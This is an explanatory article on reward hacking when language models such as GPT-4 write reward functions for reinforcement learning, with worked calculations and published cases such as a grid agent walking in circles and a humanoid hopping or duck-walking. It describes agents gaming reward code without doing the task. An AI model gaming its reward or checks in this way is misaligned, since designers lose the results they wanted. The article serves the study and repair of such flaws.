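# Reward hacking of reward code written by language models

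## How language models write rewards, and what counts as an exploit

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a maze or a simulated robot. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. A separate piece of code, the reward function, computes the reward. People usually wrote this code by hand, but since 2023 researchers have also used large language models to write it. These models can turn a sentence such as "open the cabinet door" into a working reward function.

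Agents often find behaviour that earns a lot of reward without accomplishing anything. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it predates language models. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting "powerups" instead of following the track. A reward function written by a language model can have the same kind of flaw. It is less clear what happens to the flaw when an automated system has the model rewrite the reward function repeatedly.

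### States, actions and returns

At each step the agent observes a state (the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, say), chooses an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The rule by which it chooses is its policy, usually a neural network. One attempt from start to finish is an episode. The total that training tries to raise is the return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

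$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its original value. Because both the environment and the policy can involve chance, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim of training as finding the policy π with the highest expected return, written J(π) in the literature.

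In the systems described here, the policy never receives the instruction, so the reward is its only information about what the designer wanted.

The simplest reward is a sparse reward, which the agent receives only once, when it completes the task. An agent acting more or less at random may never get that far, and so may never receive any reward. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a small grid world where they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal square. With only the sparse reward, agents completed the task in 2.3% of episodes at the end of training. With a reward written by people that also gave credit for intermediate steps, they completed it every time.

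A dense reward gives the agent credit for partial progress, and adding such intermediate rewards is called reward shaping. The agent can then pursue each intermediate reward for its own sake. One restricted form, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but language models do not keep to this form when they write rewards without constraints. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that the two best-known systems, Text2Reward and Eureka, both fall outside the guarantee, so a badly written term can change which policy is best.

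### What the code looks like

The function below condenses an example from *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023). A language model wrote the original for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation.

```
def reward(object_rot, goal_rot, object_pos, fingertip_pos, object_angvel):
    rotation = exp(-30 * rotation_error(object_rot, goal_rot))
    distance = exp(-10 * nearest_distance(fingertip_pos, object_pos))
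    spin     = norm(object_angvel)
    penalty  = exp(-5 * (spin - 0.5)) if spin > 0.5 else 0
    return 0.5 * rotation + 0.3 * distance - 0.2 * penalty
```

The code has three reward terms. The rotation term equals 1 when the object points exactly the right way and falls towards 0 as the error grows. The distance term does the same for the gap between the object and the nearest fingertip. The third term is a penalty based on how fast the object spins. The last line adds up the weighted terms, and the agent receives the sum at every step.

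This is a revised version. In the first draft, as printed in the paper, the distance term was the distance itself with a plus sign, so the hand received more reward for keeping its fingers away from the object. The revision fixed that but added the spin penalty, which works backwards if it is meant to discourage fast spinning. The penalty is 0.2 per step just above the threshold of 0.5, but less than 0.02 at a spin of 1.0, because the exponential shrinks as the spin grows. Both mistakes are easy to miss on a quick read, and neither stops the program from running.

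People make such mistakes too. In a survey that Ma and colleagues cite, 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the results were sub-optimal. These difficulties are much of the reason for having language models write rewards instead.

### Writing the reward once

In one-shot generation, the language model writes the reward code without seeing how any agent behaves under it. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives GPT-4 a sentence stating the goal and a short description of the environment in the style of Python classes, which lists the robot's parts, the objects and the names of their variables. The simulator provides some quantities that a real robot would have to estimate. The prompt also includes a few helper functions and, in some runs, one example of verified reward code from a different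 task. GPT-4 returns a reward function, and a standard learning algorithm trains a policy on it.

The system runs the new code in an interpreter and returns any error message to the model until the code executes, which cut the error rate from 10% to near zero. The method still counts as one-shot because these messages concern syntax or mismatched array shapes and contain no information about what an agent does with the reward. Policies trained on the generated rewards matched or beat policies trained on expert-written rewards in 13 of 17 manipulation tasks.

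In the paper, GPT-4 tended to add the rewards for the different stages of a task in a plain sum when it had no example to copy. When it had one, on tasks such as lifting a cube, it used conditional statements to separate approach, grasp and lift more clearly. Such a condition acts as a gate, giving the reward for one term only while some other requirement holds. A plain sum allows an exploit in which the agent collects the reward for approaching the cube without ever grasping or lifting it.

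Text2Reward also has an optional stage that makes it iterative rather than one-shot. A person watches videos of the trained agent and comments in ordinary language, and the model rewrites the code accordingly.

### Rewriting the reward from training results

In iterated revision, the model is given results from policies trained on its earlier reward code. Eureka introduced the automated form in 2023.

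1. GPT-4 receives a task description and the part of the simulator's source code that defines the state and action variables. It writes 16 candidate reward functions.
2. A learning algorithm trains one policy on each candidate that runs.
3. A selection score, which in Eureka comes with the benchmark, rates each policy. The system keeps the candidate whose policy scored highest.
4. The system records the value of every reward term at intervals during training, along with the score. It gives these figures and the winning code to GPT-4, which writes 16 new candidates.

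For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each, which produced up to 400 reward functions. GPT-4's context retains only the latest winner and its statistics, so the model can't use a mistake from two rounds earlier to improve the next reward function. The loop's rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, and this main result led to much of the later work.

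GPT-4 gets figures for each term because it cannot tell from the score alone which line of code is at fault. Without these figures, the average normalised score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%. The accompanying prompt tells GPT-4 to rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero, to rescale, rewrite or discard any term that hardly changes during training, and to bring into range any term that is much larger than the others. This advice is sound for reward code that teaches the agent nothing or gives one term too much weight, and it may catch some exploits. But it does not tell GPT-4 to check whether the agent has found an unintended way to earn a term's reward. In the automated loop, GPT-4 also cannot see the agent move, because it receives only numbers.

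Wang and colleagues use a lighter loop. Their model writes one function, an agent trains on it for a short trial of 500 episodes, and the system sends back the average reward, the success rate and a written diagnosis. The model may revise the function up to three times before full training begins. Researchers are still trying to make these methods more efficient. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that earlier systems treat a task as a single whole, which makes the reward code complex and often requires human feedback or extensive search. It has the model write rewards for short subtasks instead.

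### What counts as an exploit

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. They compare two reward functions: the proxy, which training actually optimises, and the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

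In words, moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy rewards only a clean attic. Cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 2. Training on this proxy therefore favours the worse result. A proxy that rewarded cleaning the attic and the bedroom would cause no such reversal, even though it would still leave out the kitchen.

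That second proxy is safe only because the robot's options are limited to cleaning or not cleaning each room. Skalse and colleagues prove that once every possible policy is allowed, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two functions scores all policies equally. Almost any reward program that a language model could write is therefore hackable in principle. The definition is a poor guide to which programs will fail in practice, because that depends on whether training reaches a bad policy. In experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite, the proxy and the true reward rise together for a while, then the true reward suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising.

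*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a rival definition, which compares the trained policy with a base policy, such as typical human driving. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs only when training on the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as the less strict of the two definitions. A flawed reward may rank some pairs of policies in the wrong order, but it is not being hacked in this sense if the robot still earns more true reward than it would under the base policy.

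When a language model writes the reward code, that code is the proxy reward, and the true reward is usually whether the agent completed the task. An exploit is behaviour that earns high reward from the code without doing the task the code's author intended. Wang and colleagues describe a clear example from the key-and-door task, where one generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, which earned a large total reward, but it completed the task in about 5% of episodes.

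### What an exploit is not

A low success rate alone doesn't show that an agent has found an exploit, because an agent that has learned nothing also fails. The reward helps distinguish the two cases. Wang and colleagues' system warns the model of possible reward hacking if the average reward in the trial run is above 0.5 while success is below 20%. If both figures are below 0.1, it warns that the shaping may be too weak to teach anything. They rightly call the first rule a heuristic, not proof. An agent halfway through learning a long task can also show high reward and little success, and their own tests suggest that the rule sometimes raised false alarms.

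An agent can also do the task in a way nobody would want. Xie and colleagues describe a robot told to open a cabinet, which may pull the handle or drag the door open by its edge. Both methods open the cabinet, but dragging the edge is an unsafe success because it is more likely to damage the furniture and the robot. The line between unsafe success and an exploit is not sharp, because it depends on how much the author's intention covers. If the instruction had been to use the handle, dragging the edge would earn reward without doing the task. The distinction is still useful because the usual measurement, a test of task completion, catches the agent that walks in circles but passes the robot that drags the door open by its edge.

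Code that crashes is a simpler problem because no agent trains on it. Wang and colleagues run each new function in an isolated sandbox and allow up to three retries. Eureka generates many candidates at once, and for every environment, at least one of the 16 in the first round ran. Code that runs but misinterprets the environment is harder to deal with. For instance, it might confuse the number that means "turn left" with the one that means "pick up". Such a mistake is a bug in the reward, and it becomes an exploit only if a policy learns to gain reward from it.

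### Three things that can happen to an exploit

In one-shot generation, an exploit stays in the code unless a person notices it. In iterated revision, training moves the policy towards whatever behaviour the reward code rewards, while the search favours reward code that raises the selection score. An exploit that appears in one round can therefore have any of three outcomes in later rounds.

The loop may remove the exploit. If the statistics show that a reward term is high while success stays near zero, the model can rewrite the term. Another candidate may also score higher and replace the one with the exploit. The loop can remove the exploit in these ways only if the exploit lowers the selection score.

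The loop may leave a faulty term in place. All 16 candidates may share the term, so choosing among them doesn't remove it, or the model may misread the figures and change the wrong line. The agent may also collect some undeserved reward but still score well enough for its candidate to be selected in that round.

The loop may instead select for the exploit. If the exploit raises the selection score, the code that produces it beats code that teaches the task properly and becomes the starting point for the next 16 candidates. This can happen only when the score is an imperfect measure of what the designer wants, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may be imperfect. Their instruction for a simulated humanoid was to run as fast as possible, and the score measured only its forward progress. When they replaced the automatic statistics with a person's written comments, the resulting runner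 was somewhat slower but had a steadier gait, and a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it to the runner that the automated search had chosen.

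## What calculation shows about common reward terms

Anyone who has the reward code can calculate the reward for a given behaviour before training an agent. They can choose a behaviour that leaves the task undone, such as hovering beside an object, add up its reward and compare the total with the reward for doing the task. This shows what the agent could gain from the behaviour, but doesn't prove that the agent will learn it.

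### Being near the target, or facing it

A common proximity term is 1 − tanh(10d), where d is the distance in metres between the gripper and the object. The term is 1 at zero distance and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. A gripper that hovers 2 cm from the object receives about 0.80 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless series of equal rewards adds up to 100 times one reward, so hovering there forever gives a total discounted reward of about 80.

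Whether this matters depends on what happens after success. If the episode continues and the gripper stays close, the agent keeps receiving the proximity reward and gets any completion bonus as well. If success ends the episode, the agent loses the proximity reward it would have received in the remaining steps. A completion bonus of 50 is then less than the 80 it can collect by never finishing.

The negative form, −d, doesn't reward lingering, because hovering at 2 cm adds −0.02 per step, but it can reward the agent for ending the episode early. Suppose an arm starts half a metre away, needs 50 steps to close the gap evenly, and ends the episode if it leaves its workspace. The full approach gives a total reward of about −13 before discounting, while leaving on the first step gives −0.5. Unless the code also has a large enough completion bonus or a penalty for leaving, the agent gets a higher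 total by leaving. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the simplest case, a constant reward at every step, which favours long episodes if it is positive and short ones if it is negative.

Orientation terms have a different weakness. A typical one is the cosine of the angle between the direction the robot faces and the direction of the target, which gives the full 1.0 per step for perfect aim from any distance. Adding the proximity term gives the robot little incentive to approach from far away, because that term is almost flat at long range. Moving from 50 cm to 40 cm raises it by about 0.0006, and the robot loses as much if its aim slips by two degrees on the way. The combined reward is still highest at the object, about 2.0 per step, so the best policy does approach, but a robot that has only made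 small movements has little evidence of that.

### A generated reward for grasping and lifting

Zeng and Xu (2023), in *Learning Reward for Physical Skills using Large Language Model*, print a complete reward function that a language model wrote for a simulated robot arm. The arm has to grasp a cube and lift it, and its gripper closes automatically on contact. Written as a formula, the reward at each step is

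$$r = -1.0\,d + 5.0\,c + 2.0\,\max(0,\,h - 0.01) - 10\,k$$

Here d is the distance from the gripper to the cube and h is the cube's height, both in metres. The value of c is 1 when the gripper touches the cube, and k is 1 when the arm collides with something.

Suppose the gripper's reference point stays 5 cm from the centre of the cube. The arm then gets a reward of 5.0 − 0.05 = 4.95 per step for holding the cube on the floor. Lifting the cube 20 cm adds 2.0 × 0.20 = 0.40, for a total of 5.35. (Both figures leave out the 0.03 that the arm gets either way because the cube's centre rests 2.5 cm above the floor.) The arm therefore gets more than 90% of the reward for lifting the cube just by holding it on the floor.

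The extra 0.40 also has to cover the risk of dropping the cube. If the cube falls out of reach, the contact payment stops and the reward drops to about zero or slightly below. Let p be the probability that an attempt to lift loses the cube for good. Holding still and lifting are equally attractive when

$$4.95 = (1-p)\times 5.35 + p \times 0$$

which gives p of about 7%. Above that risk, the code pays more for keeping the cube on the floor. The length of the episode and the discount factor drop out of the comparison because every outcome pays at a steady rate. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* uses the same method on rewards for self-driving cars. That work (2021) calculates the crash risk at which a reward function ranks driving no higher than refusing to drive, and converts it into kilometres per collision so that people can judge whether the figure is acceptable.

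The 7% break-even risk applies only if the loss is permanent. If the arm can recover the cube and lift it again after five steps, and 20 steps remain, the break-even risk rises to about 30%. A smaller lift lowers the break-even risk, since raising the cube by 1 cm adds only 0.02 to the reward per step and a 0.4% risk of permanent loss cancels that gain.

This analysis is based only on reading the code, and Zeng and Xu report no policy that held the cube on the floor. When they trained on this reward without revising it, three of five runs reached 100% success within 50,000 steps, while no run with a sparse reward learned the task in that time. The successful runs suggest that dropping the cube was not a serious obstacle in their simulator. The same reward function could fail with a heavier object or a weaker grip.

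The paper also includes a revision that would not fix the imbalance. The language model received ten samples in which the arm had not yet touched the cube, and it recommended doubling the weights on distance, contact and height. That was reasonable advice for an arm that couldn't reach the cube. But it doubles the rewards for both holding still and lifting, so the break-even risk stays at about 7%. Raising only the height weight, from 2 to about 25, would increase that risk to roughly 50%.

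### A wrong optimum or stalled learning

An arm could hold the cube on the floor for either of two reasons. The reward may have a wrong optimum, meaning that holding still yields the most reward. Or learning may have stalled, meaning that lifting yields more but the agent settled on the easier reward before it learned to lift well.

If the unwanted behaviour earns the most reward, more training or a better learning algorithm makes the agent more likely to find it. If the agent has only stalled before reaching the intended behaviour, then more training, more exploration or an easier starting position may be enough, although the agent can also stay stuck however long it trains.

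In the grasping example, whether lifting or keeping still earns more reward depends on the agent's skill. A trained arm that drops the cube 2% of the time earns more by lifting. An untrained arm, whose movements include random noise for exploration, may drop it far more often, in which case its early experience favours keeping still. A calculation that assumes a skilled arm would not show this.

Zeng and Xu did observe stalled learning in another task, in which the arm had to push a pair of scissors to a target position. At one stage the reward penalized the distance from the gripper to the scissors with a weight of 9.32 and the distance from the scissors to the target with a weight of 3.16. It also added a bonus of 5.08 per step once the scissors were within 5 cm of the target. The policy learned to touch the scissors without pushing them. Zeng and Xu explain that the gripper easily loses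 contact when it first pushes, which lowers the reward. With these weights, slipping 1 cm away from the scissors cancels the gain from pushing them almost 3 cm closer to the target.

Completing the task still gives the most reward under these weights. Touching the scissors while they are 15 cm from the target gives about −0.7 per step, or −17 over the 25-step episode. An arm that delivers them with ten steps to spare receives about 47 in those ten steps alone. The policy had stopped at a lower reward that it could already get.

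An earlier revision had helped to create this situation. Under the original weights, 0.5 for reaching and 2.0 for pushing, the arm failed to reach the scissors, so the language model recommended more weight on reaching. The arm then reached the scissors and stayed there. In the next round, the language model ranked samples by how close the scissors were to the target, and a fitting procedure changed the weights to 2.05 for reaching and 12.72 for pushing. If the arm slipped 1 cm away from the scissors, the lost reward now cancelled the gain from less than 2 mm of progress toward the target, and the policy began to push. In this one example run, revision first introduced an unwanted incentive and then corrected it, although the policy kept training throughout, so the new weights may not fully explain the change.

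### Extra reward that cancels out

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a short track where each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100 and a step in the right direction gives an extra 3. One step forward and one step back then give a total reward of 1. Without discounting, a cyclist who shuttles back and forth for long enough gets more reward than one who reaches the goal.

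The remedy is to take back on the return trip what the agent earned on the way out. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this for any task. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that look closer to success. For a move from s to s′, the extra reward is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

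Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. In an endless task, the last term goes to zero because γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In a task that ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on the starting state. The extra reward therefore lowers the return of every policy from that state by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. Klassen notes that nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

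The proximity term becomes harmless in this form. If Φ = 1 − tanh(10d), a gripper hovering at 2 cm receives 0.99 × 0.80 − 0.80, or about −0.008, per step, whereas the plain term gave it 0.80. The gripper still receives a positive reward when it moves far enough towards the object in a step, so the term can guide learning.

Potential-based shaping is guaranteed only to preserve the ranking set by the original reward, so if that reward is wrong, the shaped reward is wrong in the same way. Müller and Kudenko stress that the incentive to finish in the goal state has to come from the original reward, because shaping cannot create it.

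The potential must also be zero in every final state, including when a time limit cuts the episode off. If the code does not set it to zero in a 25-step episode, a gripper that finishes 2 cm from the object keeps about 0.62 in extra reward. That is far less than it would get if it were rewarded at every step, but it is enough to change the ranking when the original reward is small. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which concerns training a controller for language-model agents, states the theorem for episodes of fixed length and includes the zero in the definition. Its experiments use no shaping, so the issue does not arise.

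The guarantee also doesn't cover how fast the agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, this kind of shaping has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates of each action's value, so a potential can improve the agent's first guess or give it more to unlearn. Learning can be slow even with a perfect potential. When Müller and Kudenko used the true value of every state as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid, agents whose estimates started at 0 quickly learned a route, but those that started at −1 or 1 had not converged after 100,000 steps.

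A small movement in the right direction can also earn a negative reward. For the hovering gripper, this happens when a step brings it less than about 0.8 mm closer, because discounting subtracts more than the movement adds. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but the reward is misleading for an agent that moves in small steps, so learning can still stall.

### Why generated code usually lacks this form

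The usual interface makes potential-based shaping hard to write. Zeng and Xu asked their model for a function of the observation at the current step. Such a function receives neither the previous state, whose potential it would need to subtract, nor the discount factor. Their prompt also asked the model to identify the relevant signals and reward them until the task was complete, which could easily lead it to give a reward at every step.

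A richer interface alone doesn't solve the problem. The functions in Wang and colleagues' system can store information between steps and receive information about when an episode ends. A model could use this to write potential-based shaping, but the system doesn't require it to. Wang and colleagues say their generated rewards do not enforce the discount correction and may include other terms, such as penalties for standing still.

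Often there is also no original reward to preserve. In the grasping code, the reward consists of terms for distance, contact and height, plus a collision penalty. Making the first three terms potential-based would cause them to cancel, leaving the agent with only the penalty. Someone would first have to supply a reward for lifting the cube, such as the sparse success signal.

Reward code without the form may still do no harm in a particular environment, but each function needs its own check. Ng and colleagues proved that, without knowing more about the environment, a designer cannot be sure that any other kind of addition will preserve the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

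A language model can supply the potential instead of writing the reward code. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* has the model score progress towards the current subgoal from 0 to 1, then uses a fixed formula to turn the scores into shaping rewards. The paper tests the formula on a three-state problem with four sets of potentials, including deliberately bad ones 10 to 20 times as large as the base reward, and the best policy never changed.

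That check doesn't cover a change of subgoal, which the printed formula handles incorrectly. The formula uses the same subgoal for both potentials in a step. When the agent finishes one subgoal and starts another, the potential at the end of one step and the potential at the start of the next refer to different subgoals, so they don't cancel. If the finished subgoal scores 1 and the new one scores 0, the agent keeps a reward of nearly 1. Using the new subgoal in the first of these potentials would make them cancel.

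### Paying once, or only under a condition

Even without the full guarantee, designers can limit an exploit by rewarding each milestone only once. Wang and colleagues' interface lets the reward function record that the agent has already picked up the key. Without that record, an agent given a bonus of 0.2 for every pick-up can collect it repeatedly by dropping the key and picking it up again. Doing this every two steps is worth about 10 at a discount factor of 0.99, compared with 1 for the task reward and at most 0.2 for a one-time bonus.

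The same change would help in the grasping example. If the arm received the 5.0 for contact only once, the reward per step after that would be −0.05 for holding the cube on the floor and 0.35 for lifting it, so lifting would be worth trying even for a clumsy arm.

Wang and colleagues point out that one-time bonuses can still distort behaviour. Suppose an agent is right beside a goal worth 1, and an unnecessary object nine steps away carries a bonus of 0.2. Fetching the object and returning to the goal earns about 1.02 after discounting, so the agent makes the pointless trip. Because the agent can collect the bonus only once, the damage is limited to the size of the bonus.

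A related method rewards only improvement on the best result so far. *COBALT* (2026) uses this method in a reward for language models that write programs over several attempts. In its preliminary studies, rewarding each program in proportion to the tests it passed encouraged the models to keep producing partly correct programs. *COBALT* instead uses a staged reward for correctness and adds a small term for the change from the best earlier attempt. A model that repeats its best result gets nothing from the added term. For a robot arm, the equivalent would be a reward given only when the gripper gets closer to the object than it has been before.

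A gate, which is a condition that switches a reward term on, works only if it controls the term that causes the problem. In the grasping code, a designer might reward height only while the gripper holds the cube. The arm could then no longer earn height reward by knocking the cube into the air, but it would still receive 4.95 for holding the cube on the floor. Giving the 5.0 for contact only when the cube is off the floor would remove that reward, but it would also remove the reward for grasping, which the arm has to learn before it can lift.

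A smaller reward for the early stage is a reasonable compromise, because it still rewards the arm's first grasp. Suppose contact gives 0.5 while the cube is on the floor and 5.0 once it is above the floor. Holding the cube still on the floor then gives 0.45 per step and lifting it by 20 cm gives 5.35, so lifting is better unless the risk of losing the cube exceeds about 92%.

The agent only has to satisfy the condition as written, and this also applies to a gate that requires contact with both hands. When the gate is on height, an arm that raises the cube by 1 mm earns about 4.95 of the 5.35. It would also pass Zeng and Xu's success test, which checks only that the gripper is touching the cube and the cube is off the floor.

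## Exploits recorded in published systems

Published papers describe agents that learned to gain reward without completing their tasks. In most of these cases, the agent exploited a reward term that had a sensible purpose. The cases below are grouped by the kind of term.

### Rewards that repeat at every step

The simplest case is from Wang and colleagues' key-and-door task on an 8-by-8 grid. The agent received a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and it walked in circles to collect it. The agent had to move forward to reach the goal, but reaching it would end the episode and stop the step rewards.

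The paper gives a discount factor of 0.99 but not the step limit or the size of the goal reward. Assume the usual values for MiniGrid, the software behind the task: an episode lasts at most 640 steps, and reaching the goal at step t gives 1 − 0.9 × t/640. An agent that collected the bonus on every step until time ran out would get

$$0.02 \times \frac{1-0.99^{640}}{1-0.99} \approx 2.00$$

An agent that also collected it on every step, but reached the goal at step 40, would get

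$$0.02 \times \frac{1-0.99^{40}}{1-0.99} + 0.99^{39}\times 0.944 \approx 0.66 + 0.64 = 1.30$$

Neither agent can move forward at every step, because both have to turn and the second also has to pick up the key and open the door. If both collect the bonus on the same share of their steps, circling gives more reward once that share is above about 48%. The smallest possible circle, around four squares, alternates forward moves and turns, so its share is 50%. A loop around the edge of a three-by-four block takes ten forward moves and four turns, a share of 71%. That loop earns about 1.43, while an agent that finished at step 40 with the same share would get about 1.11.

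On these assumptions, the wrong behavior earns the most reward, so more training would not have helped, but a smaller bonus would have. At 0.009 per step, an agent that can reach the goal by step 40 earns more by finishing than by collecting the bonus on every remaining step. The function may have been even easier to exploit if it rewarded the "forward" action rather than actual movement, because the agent could then have collected the bonus by walking into a wall for the rest of the episode.

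The circling agent stood out because it had a high reward but a success rate of only about 5%. Wang and colleagues print the full revision history of a milder case on the same task. The first reward function gave one-time bonuses of 0.2 for the key and 0.25 for the door, plus 0.01 for every step on which the agent held the key. Holding the key indefinitely would earn about 1.0, roughly the same as reaching the goal, so the agent had little reason to hurry. It completed 29% of its trial episodes.

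The model's first revision removed the repeating bonus for holding the key and added a reward for getting further across the grid than before, and success in the next trial rose to 67%. The second revision brought success to 78% but added new continuous bonuses for exploring. The third removed those bonuses, and the final agent completed the task in 99% of episodes.

The system's reward-hacking warning probably played no part in the first of these repairs, because it applies only when success is below 20% and this agent was at 29%. The prompt for every revision included an instruction not to add per-step bonuses. The model may have fixed the fault by following that instruction, without anything in the system having detected it.

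### Rewards for the early stages of a task

Zeng and Xu recorded a robot arm that touched a pair of scissors without pushing them. This behavior resulted from a revision in which the system raised the reward's weight on reaching from 0.5 to 10.5 in one update, the largest increase it allowed, and left the weight on pushing at 2.0.

Three rounds of fitting the reward weights to the language model's rankings corrected the fault without anyone labelling the behaviour as an exploit. By then the weight on pushing was about 21 and the weight on reaching about 2.6, and both stayed nearly constant afterwards. The correction worked because the model ranked attempts by how close the scissors were to the target. Ranking them by how close the gripper was to the scissors would have strengthened the fault.

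In the touching task, the same procedure changed what the reward function counted as a touch. The first version gave a bonus of 10 per step when the contact force was above 1 newton. The policy produced many lighter contacts, the language model classed them as successful, and the procedure lowered the threshold to 0.127 newtons. This did no harm because the benchmark's own test accepts any contact. But if a task had required more than 1 newton, the same steps would have lowered the standard to match what the policy was already doing.

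### Rewards for speed and posture

Ma and colleagues print the full exchange in which a person's comments guided GPT-4 in writing reward functions for the running humanoid. The first function rewarded forward speed and penalised falling, energy use and joints at their limits. The robot learned to move forward in squat jumps.

The person watched it and asked for the robot to run. GPT-4 added a reward for alternating the legs, a reward for an upright torso and a penalty for having both feet off the ground. The new robot alternated its legs but stayed in a deep crouch, which the person called a "duck walk". The torso reward depended on how upright the torso was, not on its height, so a robot crouching with a straight back could earn it in full.

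GPT-4 then doubled the torso reward, added a reward for height and set the whole reward to −1 whenever the torso was too low. The robot trained with this revised reward hopped forward on one foot.

The code for the legs may have contributed to the hopping. At each step it gives a reward of |a − b|, where a and b are numbers that the comments describe as the legs. This rewards a difference between the legs whether or not they alternate, so a robot could earn it by holding one leg in front of the other. To stop the hopping, GPT-4 added a penalty for using the legs unequally, written as |a + b − 1|. The penalty is zero when both numbers are 0.5, but also when one is 1 and the other is 0, which still earns the robot 1 from the original leg term. Together, the two terms favour the uneven posture that the revision was meant to prevent. The printed function doesn't show which joints a and b measure,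 so this explanation for the hopping is possible but not established.

The revision meant to stop the hopping also left out two earlier fixes, the penalty for a low torso and the reward for height. The person noticed the missing penalty and asked for it back, and GPT-4 restored it. The person did not mention the height reward, and GPT-4 never restored it.

Whether the three gaits were exploits depends on what "run" means. All three earned the reward for forward speed, and a score based on forward progress would have counted them as successes to the extent that they were fast. A person had to watch the robot to see what was wrong with them. Each revision addressed the fault that person had named, but the first two revisions each led to a new fault.

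### Requirements missing from the code

Sometimes the code has no term for something the user wants. Xie and colleagues asked for a reward to make a four-legged robot called Ant lie down. The robot lay down the wrong way up. After a user commented on which way its torso should face, GPT-4 rewrote the code, and the robot trained with the new reward lay down as the user wanted.

The paper attributes this to ambiguity in the instruction, which is fair, since "lie down" doesn't specify which way up the robot should be. But it also reports a 98% success rate for the same task, which the authors judged by watching 100 attempts. The two results may come from different reward functions. Even so, a robot on its back could count as lying down when that was not what the user wanted, so the success rate depends on whether the judges considered orientation.

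Other omissions made tasks easier. For opening a door, GPT-4 wrote a reward that left out the last stage of the expert's version, holding the door steady. The policy learned faster than with the expert's reward and finished the task slightly differently. For turning a tap, a generated reward let the robot use only one side of its gripper, which also made success easier. These policies completed the tasks as the benchmark defined them, so they are not clear exploits, but they show that a generated reward can outperform an expert's partly because it has fewer requirements.

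An omission can also slow learning without giving the agent any extra reward to collect. In another door-opening reward, GPT-4 left out the change in the door's position, which removed information about whether the door was opening, and the policy learned more slowly.

### Rewards written by people

Rewards written by people have had the same weakness as the key-and-door reward. Randløv and Alstrøm's circling cyclist and the boat that Skalse and colleagues describe could also earn the same reward repeatedly without finishing the task.

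Ma and colleagues also print a human-written reward with a less obvious fault. Two robot hands have to bring the spout of a kettle to a bucket. The code adds the distances from the five fingertips of each hand to the handle it should hold, and both totals have to be below 0.7 before a further term switches on. This gate is meant to reward the hands for bringing the spout and bucket together once they have reached the handles. The term is

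$$0.5 - 2d$$

where d is the distance in metres between the spout and the bucket's handle. It is positive only when d is below 25 cm. At 35 cm it is −0.2, so a hand that moves just close enough to switch the term on loses reward. The training record fits this. The right hand's average total fell to about 0.4, but after the first reading the left hand's stayed between 0.81 and 1.02 in eight of nine readings, just outside the gate. The final success rate was 11%.

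GPT-4 received this reward and its training record, and its revision reached 91%. One change replaced the term with 1 − 2d, which is positive for d below 50 cm, and gave it a weight of 5. GPT-4 explained that the original term was too small, but didn't mention that it could be negative. GPT-4 also changed the other terms, so it's unclear from the record which change made the difference. Still, a model can evidently improve a faulty human reward without identifying the fault.

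Some faults in generated code seem to come from the way language models write it. Wang and colleagues found functions that treated MiniGrid's action numbers as compass directions. Someone who had built the environment would be unlikely to make this mistake. The mistake seems to depend on how much the prompt explains. When the researchers gave the models a complete description of the interface, none of the accepted functions they checked used an invalid action number or an undocumented variable. That check would miss a valid number used with the wrong meaning.

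Language models probably also lose earlier fixes more often than people do. GPT-4 wrote out the humanoid's whole reward function again in every round, so any line could disappear while it was changing something else. People can delete lines by accident too, but they usually edit an existing file and leave the other lines alone.

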